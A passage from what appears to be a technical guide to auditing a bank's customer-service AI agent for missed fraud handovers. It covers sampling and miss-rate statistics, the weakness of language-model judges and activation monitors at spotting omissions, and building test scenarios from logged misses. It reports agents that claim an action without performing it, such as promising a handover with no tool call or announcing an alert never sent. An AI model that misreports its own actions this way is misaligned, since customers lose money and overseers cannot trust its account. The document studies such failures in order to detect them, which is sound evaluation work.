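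Webber warns that finding nothing in a small sample gives a misleading impression of perfection, so people who evaluate their own work have a reason to keep the sample small. A team that reads 50 rejected sessions is less likely to find a miss than one that reads 500. Reporting the interval removes this incentive, because a smaller sample produces a wider interval.

Small samples also tend to make the miss rate look too low. Webber considered a search that found 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, and calculated the miss rate auditors would estimate if they sampled 100 of the retrieved documents and 100 of the rest. The search had missed 75% of the relevant documents, but the average estimate over all possible samples was 69%.

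To combine the uncertainty from all the groups, Webber recommends a simulation. A computer repeatedly draws a plausible total for each group, based on what the reviewers found, and calculates the rate from those totals. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In his tests this was more accurate than the usual "plus or minus" formula, which assumes a symmetrical bell curve. The bank's interval extends 5 points below the estimate and 16 above it, so it is not symmetrical.

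Even with this uncertainty, the stratified design is better than a simple random sample of 900. Its typical sampling error is about 5 percentage points, compared with about 8 for the random sample, using the usual formula as a rough guide. The bank would have to read about 2,100 random sessions to match it. But most of the improvement is at the lower end of the range. The upper end barely differs, at 52% with one design and 54% with the other, because so few of the 45,500 unlikely sessions were read.

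### The general formula

The same method works for any number of groups. For each group, the auditors need the total number of sessions (*N*), the number read (*n*), the number of misses found (*m*) and the number of correct actions found (*c*).

estimated misses (*M*) = the sum of *N* × *m* ÷ *n* over all groups

estimated correct actions (*C*) = the sum of *N* × *c* ÷ *n* over all groups

miss rate = *M* ÷ (*M* + *C*)

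Lawyers usually calculate **recall**, the share of relevant documents that the search found. The miss rate is 1 minus recall.

A group can contain both misses and correct actions. The bank's handover group, for example, would contain some misses if the agent were often late. The worked example assumes the agent was never late.

Reviewers will also mark some sessions "unclear". The bank can calculate the miss rate twice, first counting all the unclear sessions as due and then counting none as due. If the two results are far apart, a better rule will help more than a larger sample. A single unclear session in the largest group would add 152 possible misses.

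The formula works only if every session belongs to exactly one group and the auditors draw at random within each group. They also have to fix the groups before they start reading. If a reviewer finds a miss in the "unlikely" group and someone then adjusts the screen to move that session into the "likely" group, the sample no longer represents either group. The team should save the improved screen for the next audit, or re-sort all the sessions and draw a new sample.

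The list of sessions also has to be complete. Tracing software often stores only some sessions, and different parts of a system may choose them differently, so a random sample of the stored traces may not be a random sample of all sessions.

### How to divide the reading

Reading 300 sessions from each group is simple but not efficient. Auditors should read more from a group if it is large or if its sessions are hard to predict. A group in which nearly every session gets the same verdict needs less reading for its size than one in which half the sessions are misses. The standard rule, known as Neyman allocation, divides the reading in proportion to

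*N* × √(*p* × (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the share of sessions in the group with the result that the auditors are counting. For the bank, this gives 450 for the handovers, 1,200 for the likely misses and about 2,620 for the unlikely ones. Of 900 sessions, the reviewers would then read about 95 handovers, 253 likely misses and 552 unlikely ones. The verdicts in the last group are very predictable, but the group is so large that it still gets the most reading.

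This division would reduce the typical sampling error from about 5 points to about 4 without extra work. If the reviewers read 550 of the unlikely sessions and found two misses, the upper limit for that group would fall from 839 misses to about 595, and the top of the range for the miss rate would fall from 52% to 47%.

The bank can't know the shares before it has read anything. For a first audit, it can read a small batch from each group and use the results to divide the remaining time. In later audits, it can use the shares from the previous one. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ordered a similar method in *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020). The parties had to review 300 documents that they had identified as relevant before setting the size of the sample from the rejected pile. That sample had to be large enough for a margin of error of at most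 three percentage points, up to a limit of 2,500 documents.

Auditors should be wary of standard sample sizes. Lawyers often sample about 2,400 documents, which is supposed to guarantee a margin of error of two percentage points. Grossman and Cormack object that this margin is a percentage of the whole collection, not of the rare items being counted. For the bank, two percent of all sessions is 1,000, which is more than the estimated number of misses.

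It is better to choose the sample size based on what the bank will do with the result. An agent that misses 31% of fraud reports needs fixing as much as one that misses 52%, so 900 sessions are enough to decide whether a fix is needed. They may not be enough to tell whether the fix worked, since comparing two periods usually requires larger samples.

Lawyers face the same choice, and e-Discovery Team argues that the law demands reasonable effort rather than certainty. The blog also points out that reviewers disagree so often that very large samples are a waste of money. The same applies at the bank, where reading more sessions reduces the error due to chance but doesn't help if the reviewers disagree about what counts as a fraud report.

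Under the *Broiler Chicken* order, finding 70% to 80% of the relevant documents is consistent with an adequate review, though the number isn't decisive. The bank shouldn't adopt this range as a target for its agent. In a lawsuit, many of the missed documents may repeat what others contain, and the order instructs the parties to consider whether the missed ones are new and important. Fraud reports are rarely duplicates in this sense, because each one may involve a different customer's money.

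### Several sessions from one customer

A customer whose fraud report the agent missed on Monday may try again on Tuesday and Wednesday. If the wording is similar each time, the agent will probably miss all three reports. The calculations above treat the three misses as independent, so they overstate how certain the result is.

Statisticians measure this with the **design effect**:

design effect = 1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*

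Here *k* is the number of sampled sessions per customer, and *r* measures how similar the verdicts on one customer's sessions are, from 0 (no more similar than verdicts on different customers' sessions) to 1 (always the same). Suppose the 300 likely misses that the reviewers read came from 150 customers with two sessions each, and *r* was 0.5. The design effect would be 1.5, and the 300 sessions would provide only as much information as 200 sessions from 200 different customers.

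This is a minor problem in the largest group, where a random sample of 300 from 45,500 sessions will rarely include the same customer twice. It matters more among the 3,000 likely misses, because the reviewers read a tenth of them and that group has a higher concentration of people who keep asking about fraud. The bank can calculate a more accurate interval for this group by repeatedly resampling customers instead of sessions, keeping each customer's sessions together.

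The bank also has to decide whether to count sessions or people. Suppose 100 customers report fraud. The agent hands 80 of them to the fraud team at the first attempt and misses the other 20, who each try three times without success. There are 140 due sessions and 60 misses, so the miss rate is 43%, but only 20% of the customers failed to reach the fraud team. The bank should publish both figures and label them clearly, because the session rate measures how often the agent mishandles a report and the customer rate measures how many people it fails.

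Keeping only each customer's latest session would be a mistake, because a customer who got through on the third attempt would look like a success and the two earlier misses would disappear. Exact copies, however, should be removed. The *Broiler Chicken* order requires parties to remove duplicate documents before they search, and the bank should do likewise if, say, a software fault has stored one session several times.

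### Combining random and targeted reading

*How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) gives the most practical advice on choosing sessions. Husain and Shankar also wrote the guide on hamel.dev, which describes its contents as "sharp opinions" and "not universal truths". They base their sampling advice on teaching and consulting experience, not on experiments comparing sampling methods.

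Husain and Shankar list five methods, starting with the most exploratory:

| Method | Main weakness, according to Husain and Shankar |
|---|---|
| Random selection | A small batch can miss rare cases |
| Grouping similar sessions and reading some from each group | The result depends on how the software forms the groups |
| Reading extreme cases, such as very slow sessions | An extreme value may have nothing to do with quality |
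| Using a model to flag likely failures | The model favours problems it already knows how to find |
| Following up negative feedback | Users don't report every problem |

They advise teams to explore widely at first, then rely more on targeted signals as they learn what goes wrong, while keeping some random sessions in every batch. For rare failures, they recommend searching for related signals, such as retries, unusually long sessions or a known pattern in what users write.

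Retries and long sessions are less useful signals for missed actions, because a missed action often leaves a short, uneventful chat. The customer's own words are a better guide. The reviewers could search sessions without a handover for phrases such as "I didn't buy this" or "I've never been there".

hamel.dev suggests reading at least 100 new sessions in each round of review. This may be enough to discover common problems, but 100 random sessions at the bank would contain only about four fraud reports. Nobody could calculate a useful miss rate from those.

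Husain and Shankar also describe active learning, in which software chooses the next sessions to read based on the reviewers' latest verdicts. In Shankar's demonstration, Claude Code groups similar traces, selects examples for a person to label, and then looks for similar or different failures. This collects varied examples quickly, but the sample is no longer random. The bank can use these sessions to improve its rules and its screen, but it can't simply add them to the sample it uses to estimate its miss rate.

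Grossman and Cormack recommend targeted searches of the discarded pile for another reason. Most relevant documents in a lawsuit resemble each other, but a few unusual ones may be far more important, and a search can miss those few and still have high recall. At the bank, the unusual sessions could be ones where a customer reports fraud in another language or describes a scam without mentioning a payment. A random sample of 300 will probably contain none of them, but a reviewer who can guess what they look like can search for them directly.

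If a targeted search turns up many misses, the bank can make the sessions that match the search a separate group in the next audit, so that the misses are included properly. Suppose 400 sessions in the "unlikely" group mention a "safe account". The reviewers could read all 400, which would leave no sampling error for those sessions, and draw a random sample from the remaining 45,100. For this to work, the log has to record how each session was selected, which group it was in, and the size of that group at the time.

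A language model can also go through every session, which removes sampling error. In *Insights Generator*, Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built for Scale AI. Some of its agents read a sample of traces and propose patterns, and others test each pattern on all the traces and report how common it is. For one set of difficult exam questions, the system reported that in 94 of the 112 wrong answers where the model had used Python, the code ran without errors but used the wrong mathematical model.

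Such a count covers every trace, but it is only as accurate as the language model that labels them. If the bank's labeling model misses vaguely worded fraud reports, it will miss them across all 50,000 sessions, so people will still have to read a random sample to estimate how many it missed.

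## Can a language model find the missed actions?

A language model could read all 50,000 of the bank's sessions every month, and if its verdicts were reliable, the reviewers could stop sampling. Several recent studies have found that models are much worse at noticing that something is missing than at noticing that something is wrong, though some ways of asking work better than others.

### Missing things are harder to spot than wrong ones

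Fu and colleagues documented the problem in *AbsenceBench* (2025), a test in which a model compares an original document with an edited copy. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, which builds on that work, models found insertions with F1 scores of 86% to 99.5%, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% on omissions. (F1 combines the share of real changes that a model finds with the share of its reported changes that are real.)

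Fu and colleagues attribute the low scores to attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate pieces of text, because a gap contains no text to relate to. Scores regained much of what they had lost when the researchers marked each place where they had removed something. An auditor can't do that without already knowing where the gaps are.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, planted errors in answer keys, which are lists of every acceptable answer to a question. Models reviewing the keys caught wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. The models also objected to correct keys, so some of these catches were luck. After subtracting false alarms, the detection rate was 0.30 for wrong entries and 0.09 for missing ones, though the rate for missing entries was too uncertain to rule out zero.

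The researchers also measured how well models produce complete lists. They gave models a short list of words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged the words one at a time or tried to list all the words that fit. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models tested, F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing. Listing scored lower than judging at every size. When the same models wrote the rule as a small program instead, they scored about 0.99.

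These models answered without reasoning first. Reasoning almost eliminated the gap for GPT-5.1 on a task with a simple rule, reducing it from 0.26 to 0.01. It helped less when models had to write tests for code, where the prompt supplies no simple rule. The gap on that task shrank from 0.27 to 0.10 for an Opus model and did not improve for GPT-5.1.

The bank can use this distinction to divide the work. A program should check mechanical rules such as "The session is not in the fraud queue by the agent's second reply." A person or a model has to judge whether the customer reports, in any words, a payment they didn't make.

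### A test with 500 pairs of clinical notes

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* is the most detailed test of how well judges detect omissions. It is by the team that counted errors in AI-written notes for *One note in three*. The team works at Composo, which builds commercial evaluation tools, and designed the main method the paper recommends. The team has published the note pairs and prompts so that others can check the results.

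To test whether a judge notices a missing fact, researchers need notes that they know are missing one. The team first considered using clinicians' notes from two public datasets, but all 98 it checked differed materially from the transcripts of the consultations they described, so it made its own answer key. A model listed the facts in each transcript, other models checked the list, and the team repaired the clinician's note to match.

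The team then made flawed copies of the repaired notes, each with a single planted error. The flawed copy lacked a fact in 298 of the 500 pairs and contained an added or altered one in the other 202. Removing a fact completely was difficult, and 55 of 126 attempts failed the team's checks, mostly because the note still contained the fact somewhere or no longer read naturally.

The team tested eight judge designs, which combined three choices:

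- The judge checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether anything important was missing.
- It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10.
- It answered once, or the team combined eight answers.

All eight used the same GPT-family model with no reasoning, to reflect the cost and speed limits that companies typically work under.

The main measure, **paired discrimination**, is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note below its correct twin, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

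Even these figures overstate how well the judges would perform in ordinary use, where a judge sees one note and has no correct version to compare it with. On single notes, no design was usable. The one that caught the most omissions flagged 42.3% of the notes with a missing fact, but also 32.1% of the correct ones.

The choice of model matters too. The team ran two of the designs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and one of them flagged about 20% of the notes that had an omission and 2% of the correct notes. With the same prompt, the GPT-family model flagged 4.7% and 5.7%. But Gemini still did far better on added or altered content (0.96) than on omissions (0.68). It also couldn't run with reasoning switched off, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model itself.

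### Changes that did not help

The team tried five kinds of change to the judges. The table gives one comparison for each.

| Change | Notes with an omission flagged | Correct notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Also ask whether anything is missing | 9.6% → 40.3% | 8.9% → 31.8% |
| Ask for a score instead of yes or no | 40.3% → 4.7% | 31.8% → 5.7% |
| Combine eight answers instead of using one | 4.7% → 8.3% | 5.7% → 6.5% |
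| Add an explicit instruction to report important omissions | 13.1% → 25.6% | 12.1% → 12.1% |
| Let software rewrite the prompt | 13.0% → 8.4% | 6.4% → 6.4% |

The first three changes mostly raised or lowered the judge's threshold for flagging any note. If the bank added "also check whether the agent forgot anything" to its judge's prompt, it might get many more flags without learning much about which sessions contain missed actions.

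Explicitly telling a judge to report omissions raised detection without causing more false alarms. The team tested this on a judge that Composo uses in its product. The judge's original prompt stated that omissions were not errors, and deleting that statement didn't help. Even with the instruction, the judge missed about three-quarters of the omissions and flagged one correct note in eight.

GEPA, the software that rewrote the prompts, runs a prompt on examples, examines the mistakes and proposes a new version. One rewritten prompt scored 5.2 points higher than the original on paired discrimination in the 20 consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points lower in 47 new ones. If the bank tunes its judge on a few dozen sessions, it should therefore test the result on different ones.

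### List the facts, then check each one

Detection improved when the team replaced the open question "is anything missing?" with many narrow ones. In this **list-then-check** method, a model first reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the facts the note should contain. A model then marks each fact as present in the note or absent from it. On held-out pairs, this method scored 0.79 on paired discrimination for omissions, compared with 0.53 to 0.65, depending on the run, for the best of the eight designs.

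Other experiments suggest why list-then-check worked. Giving an ordinary judge the list of facts, but still asking for one overall score, raised its result from 0.57 to 0.63. The team attributes about a third of the method's improvement to the list and the rest to the separate verdicts. Letting the ordinary judge reason raised its result to 0.67, and adding the list raised it to 0.70, still below list-then-check.

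Averaging the separate verdicts can hide an omission, because one missing fact out of about 38 hardly changes a note's score. Correct notes contained an average of 95.3% of the listed facts, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. The team did better by flagging any note that was missing at least one fact graded critical. With the same verdicts and the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, this rule caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission, while a cut-off on the average caught 7.6%.

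The team built one detector as a **pipeline** of several model calls, which list the facts, grade their importance and check them. The other is a **single prompt** that GEPA had written in an earlier attempt. It tells the judge to list the facts and then check them. The prompt was no use while the judge had to answer without reasoning, but it worked once the judge had room to follow the instructions. These are the results on the full set of test notes:

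| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Correct notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer gets | The missing fact and how serious it is | A score below 10 |

The single prompt finds more and costs about a tenth as much, but the reviewer has to work out what is missing, whereas the pipeline identifies the specific fact. The pipeline is worse at spotting false content, with paired discrimination of 0.66 compared with 0.98, because adding an invented fact doesn't remove any real ones. A team that uses the pipeline needs another check for false statements.

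Both detectors miss most omissions. They do worst when a fact is missing from its usual section of the note but still appears elsewhere, for example in the reasoning behind the diagnosis. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind, and the single prompt flagged four. Less information is lost in these cases, but a clinician who looks only in the usual section won't find the fact.

People miss many omissions too. The team cites a study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions, and about the same share of the planted errors. In another study, clinicians with the source document in front of them caught 50.4% of omissions. The tasks differed too much to rank people against models.

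### The thresholds failed on real notes

The team then ran both detectors on 261 notes written by commercial products. An earlier check had confirmed an omission in 87 of them and found no error in the other 174. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of the others. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively.

Each test note was missing one fact, but the products' notes were less complete. The pipeline flagged an average of 2.0 missing facts per product note, compared with 1.1 per test note. Some of its apparent false alarms may therefore be real omissions that the earlier check missed or treated as unimportant.

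With a stricter cut-off, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 5.2% of the others. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because the team chose the cut-off using the same notes. With the original cut-off, the false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three products. The bank would therefore have to measure a judge's error rates on its own sessions, and again after any major change to its agent.

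When the pipeline flagged one of these notes that had a confirmed omission, it did identify the right omission in 34 of 45 cases, according to a rough comparison of the wording.

### One bank session, checked this way

Suppose a customer asks the bank's agent to raise their card limit and mentions that they are in Spain until Sunday. The agent asks what the new limit should be. The customer answers £3,000 and adds, "Ignore the £79 to Brightwell, that wasn't me, I'll sort it when I'm back." The agent raises the limit, the customer thanks it, and the agent wishes them a good trip.

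A judge that is asked whether the agent missed anything could easily pass this session, because the agent did what the customer wanted. With list-then-check, the judge first lists everything the customer wrote about their card, account or payments. It then compares each item with the bank's handover rule. If the rule requires a handover for any item, a program looks for the session in the fraud team's queue.

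| What the customer wrote | Handover due under the rule? | In the queue by the deadline? |
|---|---|---|
| Wants a higher card limit | No | Not checked |
| Is in Spain until Sunday | No | Not checked |
| "the £79 to Brightwell, that wasn't me" | Yes | No: miss |

The judge should see the conversation only up to the customer message it is examining, as a human reviewer would. Hiding all the agent's messages wouldn't work in a chat, because an answer like "no, that wasn't me" makes no sense without the question. The judge also has to check the exceptions, such as whether the customer later recognised the payment.

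Chen and colleagues found that models are bad at listing, so this step could fail here. But the bank's judge has the text in front of it and a rule describing which statements to pick out. In a similar task, the fact-listing model in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* recovered 646 of 650 facts that human authors had written down for the same consultations. That count excludes three of the 30 fact lists, which had failed an earlier check, so the true figure may be lower. The whole method has been tested only on clinical notes, so nobody knows how well it would work on customer chats.

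### Agents that stop before the task is done

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied agents that take actions. Its test set, SILENT-Bench, uses τ-bench's simulated airline and retail customers. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the right state.

Under one definition, a failure is an omission if the agent stops while the goal is still reachable, and a harmful action if some step puts the goal out of reach. This is narrower than the bank's definition, which counts a missed handover as an omission even if the customer got everything they asked for.

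The researchers replayed each failed run to find the step after which success was impossible. Only 66 of the 596 failures (11.1%) had such a step. In the rest, the agent could still have finished the job when it gave up, so the researchers labelled that point instead.

Under this convention, a method can score well at locating failures without any skill. In one set of retail runs, always choosing the last step was right 96% of the time. The bank avoids this problem by including a deadline in its rule. A miss occurs when the deadline passes without the required action, so nobody has to identify the step where the session went wrong.

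The researchers used AUROC to measure how well a monitor can tell failed runs from successful ones. AUROC is the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful run, with ties counting as half. A perfect monitor scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off or on how common failures are, so a good AUROC doesn't guarantee that most alerts will be correct.

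| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Language model judge (Mistral-24B) | 0.433 |
| How much the text differs from that of successful runs | 0.551 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Internal activations | 0.787 |

The judge called 99% of the runs failures, so the researchers scored it by the probability it gave for that verdict. It still did no better than guessing. One reason is that a successful run and an omission can both end with the agent politely handing the customer over to a human, and differ in what the database shows. Naagarajan and Streif also cite a study by Advani that tested five judges with five prompting methods on a newer version of the test, where no combination of judge and method scored above 0.65.

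**Activations** are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The researchers recorded them each time the agent was about to act and calculated what was normal in successful runs. They then scored each run by its most unusual step. This method needs no labelled failures, but it needs access to the model's activations, which companies that rent a model from a vendor usually don't have.

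Many failures in the test left some other sign, such as a tool error. On the 73 failures without a tool error, the activations scored only 0.624 (interval 0.523 to 0.720), which is slightly better than guessing.

These results are weak evidence about the best current judges. The main agent, Llama 3.1 8B, is a small, older model that succeeded in only 64 of 660 runs, and the researchers tested the Mistral judge with only one prompt. The simulated customers also affected the results. When the researchers had an open model play the customer instead of GPT-4o, the text comparison's score fell from 0.805 to 0.547, although the agent worked as before. A monitor that reads text may do well in a simulation partly because of how the simulated customer writes.

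### Searching for what the action would have left behind

Judges can also help auditors find misses that no rule covers yet. A search engine can't find an action that was never taken, so Manglik and colleagues instruct an agent in their trace-analysis system, Insights Generator, to imagine the text that the completed action would have produced and search for that. The agent then compares the traces that contain such text with those that don't.

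At the bank, this could help with the "safe account" scam. An agent that had warned the customer would have written something like "we will never ask you to move your money". The auditors could collect all sessions where a customer mentions a call from the bank's security team, search them for such warnings, and read the sessions without one.

The search will miss warnings with unusual wording, so some of the remaining sessions will be fine. It will also match text that only looks like an action, such as the Slack agent's announcement that it was calling the alert tool. If the software logs an action, as it does with handovers, searching the log is better. The method is most useful for warnings, questions and explanations, which exist only as text.

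Manglik and colleagues tested the whole system, not this instruction alone. They gave its report to six engineers, who used it to improve an agent that edits spreadsheets. The agent's average success rate rose from 27.0% to 57.4%, compared with 43.2% when six engineers used a report from a simpler system. On a harder set of professional tasks, reports from Insights Generator raised the success rate only from 19.4% to 20.5%. Good reports can evidently help people fix an agent, but the experiment doesn't show how many omissions the system found or missed.

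### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

Suppose a judge reads the bank's sessions that had no handover and flags 5% of them as misses. The true share of misses may differ from 5%, because the judge overlooks some misses and flags some sessions wrongly. **Sensitivity** is the share of real misses that the judge flags. **Specificity** is the share of the other sessions that it does not flag, or 1 minus the false-alarm rate.

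If *p* is the true share of misses, the flagged sessions consist of real misses and false alarms:

flagged share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives the **Rogan–Gladen correction**, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

*p* = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the detectors for clinical notes had the same error rates on the bank's sessions as on their test notes, and the pipeline flagged 5% of sessions, the estimated share with misses would be (0.05 + 0.973 − 1) ÷ (0.246 + 0.973 − 1), or about 10.5%. That is about twice the flagged share, because the pipeline fails to flag so many misses. The bank would still have to divide the number of misses by the number of due sessions to get its miss rate.

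If the single prompt flagged 5% of the sessions, the estimated share with misses would be (0.05 + 0.938 − 1) ÷ (0.369 + 0.938 − 1), or about −4%, which is impossible. The single prompt flags 6.2% of correct notes, so it should flag more than 5% of the sessions even if none of them contains a miss. Either its false-alarm rate is lower at the bank than on the test notes, or the measured rate was off by chance. The bank can't estimate the share of misses until it knows which.

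The 10.5% estimate is also uncertain because it depends on the pipeline's false-alarm rate, which comes from three flags on 112 correct notes and has a 95% interval of 0.9% to 7.6%. With a false-alarm rate of 0.9%, the estimated share of misses would be about 17%, and with a rate of 7.6% it would be negative. The bank would need roughly 1,000 correctly handled sessions to measure the false-alarm rate to within about one percentage point.

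Correcting a result with error rates measured on a different set of notes can give impossible numbers. The pipeline flagged 84 of the 261 notes from commercial products, or 32%. Correcting this with the error rates from the test notes puts the share with omissions at 135%, although the earlier check had confirmed omissions in only a third of the notes.

The bank therefore needs to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity on its own sessions. Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires a collection of known misses. The last audit found 61, but nearly all came from sessions that a screen had already marked as likely misses, so they are probably easier to recognise than average. The bank could make more by deleting the handover from the records of sessions that had a correct one. But its agent recognised the fraud reports in those sessions, so a judge may find them easy to recognise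 too. Either collection would probably lead the bank to overestimate the judge's sensitivity, which would make the corrected share of misses too low.

### Most flags are wrong when misses are rare

**Precision** is the share of flagged sessions that are misses. It depends on how common misses are, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose 1% of 10,000 sessions are misses and the single prompt has the same error rates as in its test. It would flag about 37 of the 100 misses and 614 of the 9,900 other sessions, so only about 6% of its flags would be correct.

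Naagarajan and Streif report the same problem for the monitor they built. With a cut-off that flags 10% of successful runs, 25% of its alerts are correct when 5% of runs fail, and 6% are correct when 1% fail. They conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for human review, not replace that review.

At the bank, about 750 of the 48,500 sessions without a handover are misses. With the error rates from the test notes, the two detectors would do roughly this:

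| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions flagged | 1,470 | 3,240 |
| Misses among them | 185 | 280 |
| Precision | 13% | 9% |
| Misses left unflagged | 565 | 475 |

A reviewer who reads flagged sessions would find one miss in every 8 to 12 sessions, compared with one in about 65 without a detector. That saves a lot of time if the aim is to collect examples. But either detector would leave most misses unflagged, so the bank can't assume that unflagged sessions contain no misses.

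The bank can still use a weak judge to estimate its miss rate if it uses the judge as a screen and has people read weighted samples of both the flagged and the unflagged sessions. The bank doesn't need to know the judge's sensitivity or specificity, because people decide which sampled sessions are misses. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

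## How does a recurring miss become a test scenario?

The bank's reviewers found 61 misses in last month's sample. If the developers patch them one at a time, they may not notice how many went wrong in the same way, and the next version of the agent may repeat them. So the reviewers log the misses, look for patterns, and build test scenarios from them. Most of the advice on how to do this comes from practitioners. There is better evidence on how closely a replayed session matches real use.

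### The miss log

The log has one entry for each missed action. If the agent skipped both an identity check and a handover in the same session, the reviewer makes two entries, because each action has its own rule and its own miss rate. The reviewer copies the session number, the versions and the customer's decisive words from the session record, then adds what the agent did instead, any harm to the customer, and a free-text note on what went wrong. The reviewer also records which group the session came from, since misses from different groups are weighted differently.

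The columns for the cause and the pattern stay empty at first. Husain and Shankar teach this order on hamel.dev as **error analysis**. An expert reads sessions and writes free-form notes, groups similar notes into categories, counts them, and reads more sessions until the categories stop changing. If several things went wrong in a session, the expert starts with the first, because it often causes the others. The expert also waits until later to ask why it happened, which in Husain and Shankar's experience produces better notes and lets people read more sessions.

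If the bank started with fixed categories such as "no handover" and "late handover", reviewers would file most of the 61 misses under "no handover" and lose the details that distinguish them. A language model can help group the notes, but a person has to check the result. hamel.dev warns that a model might group crashes after login with slow logins as "login issues", although they need different fixes.

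*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends starting with the twenty most recent failed runs, and including runs that look successful but skipped their final check. This first batch reveals gaps in the traces as well as problems with the agent. If a reader has a question that a trace can't answer, such as whether the handover queue was open, the team starts recording that information. The team then expands to about 100 traces and sorts the notes into roughly five to ten categories.

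### Causes that need different fixes

After grouping the notes, the reviewers look for the cause of each miss.

| Cause | Sign in the trace | Likely fix |
|---|---|---|
| The action was unavailable | The handover tool is not in the list of available tools | Correct the agent's settings |
| The agent did not recognise the condition | It treats the fraud report as something else or ignores it | Clarify the instructions, or add a separate step that checks each customer message |
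| The agent recognised the condition but did not act | Its recorded reasoning mentions fraud, but it carries on | Have software make the handover |
| The agent described the action but did not perform it | It writes that it is handing over, with no tool call | Compare the agent's promises with its tool calls before sending the reply |
| The agent tried to act, but something blocked it | The tool call ends in an error, a refusal or a timeout | Repair the tool, and add a retry or a substitute |

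Better instructions won't help if the tool was missing or broken. They may also do little for an agent that wrongly treats an action as done, like the Slack agent that announced an alert it never sent. OpenAI's *voice agent evaluation*, a guide to testing spoken assistants, warns that a natural-sounding confirmation doesn't prove that the system did the work. It recommends tracing each request from the user's words, through the tools that ran, to the resulting state of the application.

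It is harder to tell whether the agent overlooked a fraud report or noticed it and carried on, because the trace may contain no reasoning. The bank can show the model the same messages again and ask only whether the customer is reporting a payment they didn't make. If it answers yes, it can recognise the report, though it may not have done so during the session. Liu and colleagues' models could recognise many relevant skills that they failed to open while working. If it answers no, the developers should check whether the instructions mention unrecognised payments at all. Adding a line about them may be enough, as it mostly was when Vercel told its agent to use the documentation skill.

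Models can help with this diagnosis. In *Turning Fails into Features*, a talk on the agents of the automation company Zapier, Wilinski and Balocco (2025) describe reasoning models as "pretty good" at finding the root cause of a failure. They add that even a wrong explanation may point to an unusual step. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* lets models suggest causes but requires a named person to approve any cause that would change the repair or who is held responsible.

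### Finding a pattern

These are six of the 61 entries in the bank's log, shortened.

| Session | What the customer wrote | What the agent did | Cause | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20417 | "There's a payment here I don't recognise" | Explained card statements | Not recognised | £240 lost |
| 20981 | Wants a higher limit; "the £79 to Brightwell, that wasn't me" | Raised the limit | Not recognised | None yet |
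| 22310 | Has moved house; "two taxi rides on there aren't mine" | Changed the address | Not recognised | £61 lost |
| 23875 | "Someone used my card in Lyon" | Promised a handover but made no tool call | Described, not performed | £900 lost |
| 24502 | "I never bought this" | Called the handover tool, got an error, apologised | Blocked | Customer phoned |
| 25118 | Wants a new card; "there's a £35 game purchase I didn't make" | Ordered the card | Not recognised | None yet |

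In sessions 20981, 22310 and 25118, the customer asked for help with another task and reported payment fraud in passing. The agent completed the task and ignored the report. When the developers show the model the same messages and ask directly about fraud, it finds the report every time, so the other task probably distracted it.

The bank needs a rule for when misses count as a pattern. It could require at least three misses from different customers that share a situation and a cause, or a single miss that could do serious harm. Three is only a convention. The misses should come from different customers because otherwise one person who tries three times in the same words would create a pattern. The exception for serious harm would cover someone like the customer who was about to move their savings to a scammer's "safe account".

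Of the 61 misses, 22 fit the "mentioned in passing" pattern. All of them came from the "likely" group, where each miss counts for ten, so they represent about 220 of the month's estimated 752 misses. Another eight involved the broken handover tool and represent about 80. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* uses frequency to decide which failures to measure first, but bases the final priority on the consequences and the effort of repair. By that standard, the bank should probably repair the tool first, because it can do so in a day. An ordinary software test can then check the tool without a customer conversation.

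The one miss from the "unlikely" group was a fraud report in Polish. A single miss from such a large group gives only a very rough estimate of how common this pattern is, so the bank can't rank it against the others. The reviewers should search for more sessions in other languages before deciding.

### From one session to a scenario

According to Anthropic's January 2026 guide, 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures are enough to begin with, because changes to an agent early in development usually have effects large enough to show up in a small set of tests. A more mature agent may need more and harder tests to reveal smaller improvements. The bank could start its set with session 20981, in which the customer mentioned the payment to Brightwell.

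The developers cut the session at the decision point, just after the customer writes "wasn't me" about the payment. The agent under test receives the real conversation up to that point and continues it. hamel.dev calls this "N-1 testing" and describes it as often better than an invented conversation, though less flexible. The bank's rule gives the agent two replies to make the handover, so the scenario also needs a customer who can answer between them. A language model can play the customer using a short list of facts, such as that the customer didn't make the payment and is in a hurry.

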